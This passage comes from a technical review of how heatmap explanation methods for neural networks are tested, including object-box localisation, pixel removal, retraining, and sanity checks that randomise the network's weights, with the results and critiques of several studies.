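| VGG-16 | Zennit | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP but slower than Zennit, and used more memory than either. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP scored equally on ViT-B/16, as expected, because Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP's rules to imitate AttnLRP's. The equal scores show that the operation-level approach can reproduce a specialised implementation, but not that its explanations are better.

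The lead on VGG-16 comes entirely from the test that removes the least relevant pixels first. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, Zennit's ranking damaged the output slightly more (2.72 against 2.65), and SmoothGrad's damaged it most (2.87). The two LRP programs may also have used different rules, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the software design. The paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which image dataset was used with which network, which makes the test harder to repeat.

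The text experiments used questions whose answers are passages in a given text. The paper measured how often the word fragment with the highest relevance lay inside the passage the model selected as its answer. This happened in 97.47% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.64% for Flan-T5-large. The abstract reports lower figures, 93.70% and 95.06%, which measure agreement with the correct answer. Those figures also drop when the model answers incorrectly, so the higher pair better measures whether relevance reached the model's answer. A high score shows that the attribution points to that answer, but not that it identifies the words in the question or surrounding text that led the model to it.

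## Tests on image classifiers: object boxes and pixel removal

Shared libraries let researchers run many propagation rules on the same network and tens of thousands of images. Researchers did not know the correct explanations, so they commonly scored the heatmaps using object boxes and pixel removal instead.

### Relevance inside the object's box

Kohlbrenner and colleagues ran the first large test of composites against single rules. Until then, they noted, the evidence for composites had been how the heatmaps looked to people. They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each labelled with one class, and CaffeNet on about 10,000 Pascal VOC images, many of which show several kinds of object. For VOC, they made one heatmap for each class present in an image, about 15,000 in total. They always explained the correct class, even when the network had predicted another.

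Both datasets come with boxes that people drew around the objects. The score of a heatmap is the share of its positive relevance that lies inside the box, with or without a correction for the size of the object:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{in}}{R_{tot}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{tot}}{S_{in}}$$

Here $R_{in}$ and $R_{tot}$ are the sums of positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and $S_{in}$ and $S_{tot}$ are their areas in pixels. If a box covers 20% of the image and holds 60% of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\mu_w$ is 3. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over the image has a $\mu_w$ of 1 for any box, so 1 is the chance level. For a box that covers 80% of the image, $\mu_w$ is at most 1.25, even if the box holds all the positive relevance, so small objects have the most influence on the weighted average.

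| Method | VOC, weighted | VOC, unweighted | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, flat rule at input | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, alpha 2 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite, alpha 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, alpha 1, flat rule at input | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
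| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 throughout | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 throughout | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| PatternAttribution | – | – | 1.591 | 0.698 |
| Even spread (chance) | 1 | 0.322 | 1 | 0.547 |

Two ImageNet rows in the published table are labeled as alpha 2 throughout. The row with 1.797 is almost certainly mislabeled and should be the composite with alpha 2 and no flat rule, which is otherwise missing from the table.

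On VOC, even the weakest composite scored well above the best single rule (2.475 against 2.128). On ImageNet, however, the composites with alpha 1 did no better than using alpha 2 throughout the network, and without the size correction they did slightly worse. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than tuning a rule's parameters, which fits the VOC results better than the ImageNet ones.

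The size correction also affects how large the improvement looks. Without it, Guided Backprop scores 0.710 on ImageNet, almost the same as the best composite's 0.714. The gap is larger for small objects. When the box covers at most a quarter of the image, the best composite places 0.397 of its positive relevance inside, compared with 0.312 for Guided Backprop and 0.128 by chance. When the box covers more than half of the image, all the methods approach a perfect score. On VOC, where objects are smaller, three of the four composites lead by at least 0.05 even without the correction.

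### Checking that the networks use the object

A good score on this test is desirable only if the network bases its prediction on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked whether it does by covering either the box or everything outside it with the dataset's mean colours and recording how much the logit of the correct class fell. On both datasets, covering the box lowered the logit more than covering everything outside it.

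The result is most convincing for small objects, where the difference between object and background was especially clear even though covering the box leaves most of the picture intact. A large fall is unsurprising when the box covers most of the picture. Small objects also count most in the weighted score.

However, the check gives averages, and a network can rely on the object in most images and on the background in others. Kohlbrenner and colleagues say that either dataset may contain such context effects.

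### Gradient shattering and the wrong animal

The single rules fail on the photograph of a dog and a cat described earlier. LRP-0 covers the picture with fine speckle, and alpha-beta barely distinguishes the two animals.

The speckle comes from gradient shattering. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. In the two-input network used earlier, with output $h_1 - h_2$, the neuron $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$ switches on at $x_1 = 0.5$ when $x_2 = 2$. The output is 2.49 at both $x_1 = 0.49$ and $x_1 = 0.51$, but between these points the LRP-0 score of $x_1$ changes from 0.49 to −0.51 and that of $x_2$ from 2 to 3. The z-plus score of $x_1$ changes only from 0.49 to about 0.51.

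A deep network has many such switching points, and according to Samek and colleagues, their number can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case. LRP-0 is subject to the resulting noise because it matches Gradient times Input. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) measured the effect on VGG-16 in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5%, while the heatmaps from the other rules they tested changed by 0.06% to 0.11%.

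The alpha-beta rule avoids the noise but loses class discrimination, the ability to give different heatmaps for different classes. The composites show that this loss occurs in the layers near the output. Even the composite that uses the flat rule in every convolutional and pooling layer, and so ignores everything the network computes there, still separates the two animals. It must therefore preserve the information that distinguishes them in the later layers, where it uses LRP-0 or a small epsilon. VGG-16 had learned to tell the animals apart although ImageNet training gives only one label per picture.

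Two causes may explain why the single rules rank differently on the two datasets. LRP-0 beats alpha-beta on VOC but comes last on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor ImageNet result to network depth, since they count 21 layers in VGG-16 and 13 in CaffeNet. They attribute alpha-beta's low VOC scores to the number of objects, because a rule that highlights every object assigns some relevance to the wrong boxes. Both explanations are plausible, but the study cannot separate them because the network and the dataset changed together.

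A later result seems to contradict the earlier one for VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues left the epsilon rule out of their table because it scored the same as LRP-0, which was the worst method on ImageNet. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the epsilon rule had the best localisation of all existing methods on VGG-16. The two studies used different images and different object outlines, but the size of $\varepsilon$ probably also matters. In the earlier study, it was too small to make a difference. The later study chose it by searching on separate images, and a larger $\varepsilon$ damps the neurons whose contributions nearly cancel.

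### Context, box size and the centre of the picture

A box marks where a person sees the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct heatmap highlights the water and scores badly, while a heatmap that wrongly highlights the hull scores well. The test therefore favours heatmaps that look right to people. The occlusion check reduces this concern for the average image, but it does not identify which individual images the network classified by their background.

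Boxes are also easy to hit. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images with exact outlines of the objects. Their first measure was the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. A random pixel succeeded 61% of the time. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods they could apply succeeded at least 92% of the time, so the measure does little to distinguish them.

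Scoring against exact object outlines instead of boxes gave different results. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, but the objects themselves covered only 18%, so most of a typical box was background. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradient for the class, had a perfect pointing-game score on three of the networks, but only 51% to 60% of its total attribution on those networks fell on the object. No method exceeded 60% on any network. The comparison ran LRP on only one network, a transformer, so it cannot rank propagation rules on convolutional networks, but it does show how much box scores depend on the background inside the box.

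Another problem is that photographers tend to put the object in the middle. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) includes a "centre map" as a control, which always highlights the middle of the picture and uses neither the network nor the image. For ResNet-50, this map placed 0.500 of its total attribution on the object, compared with 0.486 for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. The difference is within the margin of error, so Grad-CAM++ did no better than the control on this measure. Grad-CAM++ scored higher on the pointing game, with 0.806 compared with 0.692 for the centre map.

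Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared their heatmaps only with an even spread of relevance, which is a weaker control than a centre map. Their VOC results are probably less affected by this weakness, because many VOC objects lie away from the centre and the team resized those pictures without cropping them. They cropped the ImageNet pictures around the middle.

Even when the object's outline is exact, a localisation score counts relevance the same wherever it falls inside the object. On 200 annotated photographs of cats and dogs, Gibaru and Nyiri found that z-plus and one related rule gave the head about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. This may well reflect how VGG-16 recognises these animals, but a heatmap with the proportions reversed would get the same score.

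### Pixel flipping

Pixel flipping needs no human annotation. It tests the heatmap against the network itself. Samek and several co-authors set it out in 2017, and the later review by Samek and colleagues gives it as a short loop:

1. Calculate the attribution for one class and sort the pixels from most to least relevant.
2. Remove the first pixel in the list by replacing its value.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the class score.
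4. Continue with the next pixel, leaving the earlier ones removed.

The recorded scores form a curve, and a steeper fall counts as greater faithfulness. Researchers usually average the curves over many images. The test sorts the pixels only once, so the result depends on their order, not on how far apart their relevance scores are.

Take an image with four pixels, A to D, each worth 1 when present and 0 after removal, and a network whose score is $6\max(A, B) + 2C$. The intact image scores 8. Either A or B is enough for the first term, and D has no effect. Three heatmaps might order the pixels as follows:

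| Order of removal | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C, A, B, D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D, C, B, A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The first order has the lowest average, so it ranks as the most faithful. But after a single removal, the second order ranks higher, because removing A changes nothing while B remains. The result can therefore depend on when the experimenter stops. *Playing the Network Backward* reports separate figures for the first 5% and the first 20% of removals.

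### The curves for VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Samek and colleagues applied pixel flipping to occlusion, Integrated Gradients and an LRP composite on both networks. Removing pixels in the order given by any of the three methods lowered the class score much faster than removing them in random order. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. According to the review, this is because VGG-16 shrinks its image representation with standard pooling layers, which suit relevance propagation, while ResNet-50 uses convolutions that skip positions.

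The curves for Integrated Gradients fell by far the fastest at the start and then levelled off. In a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, removing the first 10% of pixels in the method's order eliminated most of the score, though the dog still looked almost untouched. The procedure had produced an adversarial example, an image altered in ways that mislead a network but barely change what a person sees. With occlusion and LRP, the score fell steadily until the evidence for the class was gone.

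Samek and colleagues treat the early fall as a shortcoming, because Integrated Gradients found the pixels to which the network is most sensitive but not the whole pattern it had detected. The fall can also be read in the method's favour. The score did collapse, so the method had identified pixels that affect this network's output, including for reasons a person would not recognise. The right reading depends on whether an explanation should identify whatever can change the score or the pattern that normally produces it, and pixel flipping cannot show which of these an explanation should identify.

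Noise in a heatmap also lowers its score on this test. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), Bykov, Müller and colleagues created 100 variants of VGG-16 for each image by switching off random neurons, and ran LRP on every variant. They then gave each pixel the 5th percentile of its 100 relevance scores, so that a pixel ranked high only if its relevance was high in nearly all the variants. On 300 ImageNet images, this ranking identified the most relevant pixels more accurately than ordinary LRP did. The ordinary LRP in this test was the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, which is practically LRP-0. Bykov and colleagues used a composite for their pictures but not for this measurement, so the advantage might be smaller against a less noisy rule.

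Pixel flipping is also a weak test of whether the scores have the right signs. Gibaru and Nyiri tested a rule that sends a very active neuron's relevance mainly to the inputs that excite it, and a less active neuron's relevance mainly to the inputs that inhibit it. When activations are positive, both groups of inputs receive relevance of the same sign, so the rule doesn't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. It still had the best removal score of all the rules they tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network. As in the DynamicLRP test, the score was the area between two removal curves.

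### What replaces a removed pixel

Every pixel in an image must have some value, so the experimenter has to replace the pixels that are removed. The objection that damaged images differ from the training data applies most clearly to grey or black patches, which add their own edges and textures.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests heatmaps for ResNet-18 whose pixel ratings come with a guarantee against small changes to the image. When the heatmaps came from the input layer, the first removal step lowered the network's confidence most for LRP and for RISE, a method that averages many random masks, and least for Grad-CAM. When the heatmaps came from the final layer, the first step changed the predicted class for most methods, including some that located the object poorly. The paper suggests that the grid-like pattern of these coarse maps may itself have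 disrupted the network.

A comparison with random removal doesn't fully control for this. Random removal leaves scattered holes, whereas a heatmap usually removes connected areas, and the two kinds of damage can affect a network differently. The centre map is a better control because it also removes one connected area. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* used it in the insertion test, which reverses the procedure by restoring the most relevant pixels first. A faster rise in the score counts as a better result. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.672, the centre map 0.577, the plain gradient 0.467 and a random map 0.352. A heatmap made without any information about the network can therefore beat an attribution method, because it reveals the middle of the photograph in one piece.

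Several replacements look more natural than grey. Each has a drawback of its own:

- **Inpainting** fills the hole with content estimated from the surroundings. Samek and colleagues used a simple version for their curves, yet Integrated Gradients still produced adversarial examples. A stronger method, such as a generative model, might redraw the missing part of a dog from the rest of it. The score would then stay high even though the removed pixels had mattered.
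- **Blurring** avoids hard edges but preserves colours and rough shapes. A network that relies on these may hardly react, so the test can underrate the pixels that carry them.
- **Noisy linear imputation** estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds noise. A test called ROAD uses it to deal with another problem, which is that the outline of the removed area can itself give away the class. A hole in the shape of a dog still tells the network something about dogs. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes ROAD as reducing this leakage, which is a weaker claim than removing it.

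A removal test can lose its value as evidence when an attribution method is trained on it. *Learn to Rank* trains its method directly on deletion and insertion, so high scores on those two tests are expected. The paper therefore adds results from ROAD and from object outlines, to check that the heatmaps are not merely a by-product of the training goal.

### Training a new network on the damaged images

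ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) deals with unnatural images more thoroughly. The experimenter removes the highest-rated pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The holes in the test images are not new to this network because its training images had them too. If accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels must have carried information about the class that the remaining pixels do not supply.

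But ROAR tests the new network, while the heatmap was meant to explain the original one. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in a dataset and the original network uses only the first. A correct heatmap ranks that pixel at the top. When it is removed, the new network learns to use the second pixel and loses no accuracy, so ROAR counts the correct heatmap as a failure. ROAR can also make the opposite error and give a heatmap a good score for highlighting pixels that are informative about the class but that the original network never used.

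Retraining can also make the leakage problem worse, because a network trained on thousands of images with holes can learn which hole shapes go with which class, whereas the original network can react to a hole's shape only by accident. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing five attribution methods at five levels of removal requires 25 training runs, before any repeats to measure random variation.

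In their survey of earlier benchmarks, Nishankar and colleagues list ROAR as covering only gradient-based methods on convolutional networks. ROAR's published rankings therefore don't directly show which propagation rule is better, although any result for Gradient times Input on a ReLU network would also apply to LRP-0.

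## Tests that randomise the network

The sanity check replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and tests whether the heatmap changes, whereas tests that use object boxes or pixel removal leave the network unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the check, and *Playing the Network Backward* uses it in its randomisation experiment.

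### Random weights from the output downward

The test randomises the network one layer or block at a time, starting at the output layer and continuing down to the input, and computes a new heatmap for the same class at each stage. A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained.

Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), among other measures, to compare the new heatmaps with the original. SSIM compares two images patch by patch, using the average brightness of each patch and the pattern of light and dark within it. Identical images score 1, and images with unrelated patterns score close to 0.

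The team randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and also tested smaller networks for digits and clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The Guided Backprop maps did not change at any stage, partly because of a bug that kept them identical when the early layers changed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*. In their own runs, the Guided Backprop map still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16.

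An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced pictures that looked much like Guided Backprop's. A crisp outline of a bird is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

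### Signed and unsigned scores

For Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. The bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The same should hold for LRP-0, since it matches Gradient times Input in ReLU networks.

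Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to develop Integrated Gradients, had already objected in *A Note about* to the use of absolute values in an earlier paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They examined Integrated Gradients on images of handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, these pixels always score zero, and the shared zeros push the rank correlation of absolute scores towards 1. The correlation between two sets of random positive numbers was already above 0.8 when half of the entries were zero in the same places.

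Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4. It stayed that high because each score is a pixel value times a nearly random number, so bright pixels tend to have large absolute scores in any network. Multiplying the images by random numbers gave almost the same correlation, 0.424. With the signs of the scores restored, the average correlation over 50 images dropped to 0.

The numbers in these maps thus depend on the learned weights, although the picture a person sees may not depend on them. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures and that the display of attributions needs more work. Including the signs does not help the z-plus rule, because all its scores have the same sign as the output.

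### Heatmaps for a random class

Sixt and colleagues applied the sanity check to many more methods, including most of the LRP rules then in use. They ran the DeepLIFT package and iNNvestigate, which they extended to residual connections, on 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

They also added a comparison that leaves the weights unchanged. For the same image, they explained the logit of the correct class and the logit of a random class, then measured the SSIM between the two heatmaps. The z-plus rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution and Guided Backprop were among the methods that produced almost the same heatmap for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

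Sixt and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16 and a photograph of a cat and a dog. The z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" look identical, and the reported difference between them is 0.000371 after both are scaled to the range 0 to 1.

Randomising the weights divided the methods in the same way. The first group kept an SSIM close to 1 even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. For z-plus, randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, which happens when the new logit is negative. Sixt and colleagues compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse and used the higher SSIM, so a complete reversal counted as no change. This is reasonable for z-plus, since the reversal depends only on the sign of the logit.

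Gu, Yang and Tresp had already reported the same weakness in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They used the box rule in the first layer and z-plus above it on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The heatmaps for the three most probable classes were almost identical, and so was a single heatmap made for ten classes chosen at random from the top 100.

In a third experiment, Sixt and colleagues measured where the information about the class disappears. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, passed it down to the input, and repeated this with different random numbers. At every layer, they calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence. If it reaches 1 at a lower layer, the relevance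 at the upper layer can change only the overall scale or sign of the relevance there.

All the methods that modify backpropagation, except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, reached at least 0.99. Alpha 2 beta 1 converged, while alpha 5 beta 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16 but produced noisy heatmaps. The median for z-plus was above 0.999999 on the six-layer network, so the effect doesn't require a very deep network.

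### Products of non-negative matrices

For a given image, the z-plus rule in layer *l* is a matrix $Z_l$ whose columns contain the shares that each neuron passes to its inputs. No share is negative, and if biases absorb nothing, each column adds up to 1. The heatmap is the product

$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L \, r$$

where *r* is the relevance at the top, the only term that depends on the chosen class. Suppose each layer has two neurons and divides relevance by

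$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^5 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & 0.495 \\ 0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix}$$

Class A starts with all its relevance on one neuron and class B with all its relevance on the other. The table shows how both distributions change down through the layers. The last two columns use a matrix with 1.4 on the diagonal and −0.4 elsewhere, which also conserves relevance but contains negative shares, as LRP-0 does.

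| Layers passed | Class A, z-plus | Class B, z-plus | Class A, negative shares | Class B, negative shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 | 1.40, −0.40 | −0.40, 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 | 2.12, −1.12 | −1.12, 2.12 |
| 3 | 0.532, 0.468 | 0.468, 0.532 | 3.42, −2.42 | −2.42, 3.42 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 | 9.95, −8.95 | −8.95, 9.95 |

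Under z-plus, each layer mixes the two neurons, and the difference in their relevance shrinks to 0.4 of its previous size. After five layers, the two classes have nearly the same heatmap. With negative shares, the difference grows by a factor of 1.8 per layer. The classes stay distinct, but after five layers the neurons have scores near 10 and −9, which add up to a total relevance of 1. The cancellation that makes LRP-0 noisy in deep networks therefore also lets it distinguish between classes.

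Sixt and colleagues prove the general result for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. The product of these matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which all columns are proportional. The columns of a non-negative matrix lie in a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces them with mixtures of the old ones, which lie inside the cone, so the cone narrows at each step.

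Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. The non-negative chains converged exponentially, and after seven multiplications the columns were the same to within rounding error.

If every column adds up to 1, the columns of the limit are equal. The heatmap is then a pattern multiplied by the total relevance, and the pattern depends on the image but not on the class. It depends on the image because the activations determine the shares. This explains why z-plus heatmaps changed with the question but not with the answer in the later experiment with questions about pictures. The question is an input, so it changes the activations, while the choice of answer changes only *r*.

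One z-plus layer is usually not enough for this. In the small two-input network, the lower layer's columns are (0.33, 0.67) and (1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.45, so LRP-0 at the output followed by z-plus could still separate the classes.

The theorem doesn't cover every method that failed. Sixt and colleagues could support convergence for PatternAttribution only with measurements on one set of trained patterns. Guided Backprop sets negative signals to zero during the backward pass, so matrix multiplication alone does not describe it. DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it tracks positive and negative relevance separately and lets negative weights turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.

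Gu and colleagues had proposed another explanation, that the heatmap depends mainly on which neurons are active and which activation is largest in each max-pooling group, both of which are the same for every class. LRP-0 is a counterexample, because it also sends relevance only through active neurons but gives different classes different heatmaps, as it did in the small network.

### Composites on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

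Composites use LRP-0 near the output, where the class information would otherwise begin to disappear. Sixt and colleagues tested two composites, one with alpha 1 in the convolutional layers and one with alpha 2. Randomising the weights of VGG-16 changed the heatmaps only partly.

VGG-16 ends with three fully connected layers. LRP-0 propagates relevance through them without convergence, so relevance for different classes reaches different regions of the last convolutional layer. Below that point, LRP uses the alpha-beta rule and convergence begins. This convergence happens mostly within each region, because convolutions connect only neighbouring positions. The choice of class can therefore make one region brighter and another darker, but it has little influence on which details stand out inside a region.

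This fits the results for the photograph of the dog and the cat, where composites separated the animals even with the flat rule in every convolutional layer. Fine detail in the explanation inside the dog, such as its fur, may depend little on the class "dog".

ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, which follows an average over all positions. In the backward pass, each position in the last convolutional layer therefore receives the same signal from this average. That layer has only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 convolutions connect almost every position to every other. Convergence then affects the whole image, and the composites did not prevent it.

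Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported good localisation scores for composites on VGG-16 and CaffeNet, both of which have several fully connected layers. These scores are weak evidence that the same composites would localise well on a ResNet.

### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP to make the heatmap depend on the class. It makes one map for the chosen class and another for its opposite, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative results to zero. To represent the opposite, one version spreads the score evenly over all other classes, and another reverses the signs of the last layer's weights. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) writes the first version as a single starting relevance for *N* classes, where *t* is the chosen class and $z_t$ its logit:

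$$R_t = z_t, \qquad R_n = -\frac{z_t}{N-1} \quad \text{for } n \neq t$$

These values add up to zero. Whatever is highlighted for every class cancels, leaving only the differences. Gu and colleagues report that contrastive LRP did better than LRP in the pointing game and in a test that removes parts of the image.

Sixt and colleagues point out that subtracting one class's map from another's does not undo the convergence. In the table above, the z-plus maps after five layers are (0.505, 0.495) for class A and (0.495, 0.505) for class B. Their difference is (0.01, −0.01), which becomes (0.01, 0) when negative values are set to zero. Scaling this contrastive heatmap by its largest value assigns all the relevance to the first input. That is correct here, but it is based on 1% of the relevance. If the maps converged completely, their difference would be zero everywhere, and scaling would only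 magnify rounding errors.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) compares each pixel's scores across classes. A pixel keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. In a random network with 1,000 classes, each class is equally likely to keep its score at a given pixel, so the chosen class keeps its score at about one pixel in 1,000.

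On VGG-19, the heatmap from Gradient times Input with competition went almost blank when any layer had random weights, so the method passed the check. Most of the change comes from the competition, since the plain Gradient times Input map remained visible. The check doesn't address whether the surviving pixels in a trained network are the right ones.

### The reply from developers of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended the methods that had failed the sanity check. Four of them, Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, had co-written the original LRP paper. The team compared that check with an occlusion test on three classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the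 class probability fell.

The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite order. Guided Backprop and several LRP rules lowered the probability much more than the gradient, Gradient times Input or Integrated Gradients did, but the gradient-based methods did better in the sanity check.

The occlusion test favours heatmaps that highlight edges, because blurring a patch removes its edges and texture but hardly changes a uniform area such as a lake. The failing methods tend to produce such heatmaps. The edge detector used by Adebayo and colleagues would be a useful control. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect and that different replacements give different results, but note that it at least tests the trained network that people want to explain.

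Their main objection to the sanity check concerns SSIM. For matching patches of two maps *A* and *B*, the index is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2 m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{c_2 + 2 k_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is the mean, $v$ the variance, $k_{AB}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. If the means are equal, both variances are 1 and the constants are tiny, SSIM is approximately equal to the covariance. A map that keeps half of its pattern then scores about 0.5, while pure noise scores about 0. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance is not negative, no map can score better on average than one with zero covariance. They prove the same for rank correlation. A program that ignores the network and draws new random numbers every time would therefore get the best possible result.

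Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which helps them in this comparison. But repeating the calculation on an unchanged network gives the same gradient, so its pattern comes from the weights and isn't random. The theorem shows that a lower SSIM doesn't make a method better, but not that the gradient passes the check by accident.

### What a faithful heatmap should keep

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should partly survive randomisation of the upper layers, because the lower layers keep their trained weights. They write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel for any choice of $g$, so the pixel should have no relevance before or after randomisation.

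They tested this on VGG-16 with a composite, randomising the weights above layer 12 five times. Faces, hats, the outline of a fish and a golf ball kept their positive or negative relevance, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed irrelevant.

The skip connections in a ResNet are another reason, because random weights in one block affect only part of the signal. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the end of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits still correlated with their earlier values and that the LRP heatmap barely changed. When they split the heatmap into two parts, the relevance that had passed through the skip connection was almost the same, but the smaller part that had passed through the random weights was very different.

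This argument works for tests that randomise a single inner layer. When randomisation starts at the output, the last layer has random weights from the first stage onward, so the new logit is a random combination of features, and skip connections in earlier layers do not preserve the old score.

A second theorem by Binder and colleagues does apply to the version that starts at the output. It considers two groups of inputs to a neuron with random weights, where every activation in the strong group is at least *K* times as large as any in the weak group. Given that the strong group contributes a positive amount, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is no higher than

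$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{strong}}{n_{weak}}}\right)$$

where $n_{strong}$ and $n_{weak}$ are the sizes of the groups. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is 3.2%. With nine times as many weak inputs, it rises to 9.3%. Strong activations therefore usually continue to dominate, even when the weights above them are meaningless, and the image regions that cause them should keep a large share of the relevance.

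The theorem describes one neuron. It and the other arguments justify some similarity between heatmaps after randomisation, but they do not predict how much, so they do not establish that an SSIM close to 1 is right.

### Input information instead of a score

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) suggest in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that people have misread these heatmaps. In their account, Guided Backprop and z-plus show which input information the network uses, rather than how much each pixel contributed to the decision.

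The argument starts from a single layer of neurons with random weights. A ReLU neuron is active if its weight vector points roughly in the same direction as the input, so adding up the weight vectors of many active neurons gives something close to the input. The gradient also adds up these vectors, but with positive and negative signs from the layer above, so they partly cancel. Guided Backprop avoids this cancellation by dropping the negative terms.

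For example, suppose eight neurons have weight vectors of length 1 that point in directions 45 degrees apart, and the input points along the horizontal axis. Only the neurons at 0, 45 and −45 degrees are active. If their signals from the layer above are 1, −1 and 1, the gradient is (1, −1.41), which has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the input. Guided Backprop omits the second neuron, whose signal is negative, and gives (1.71, −0.71), with a similarity of 0.92. Other random signals would change the Guided Backprop result, but it would tend to stay close to the input because every vector in the sum is on the same side as the input.

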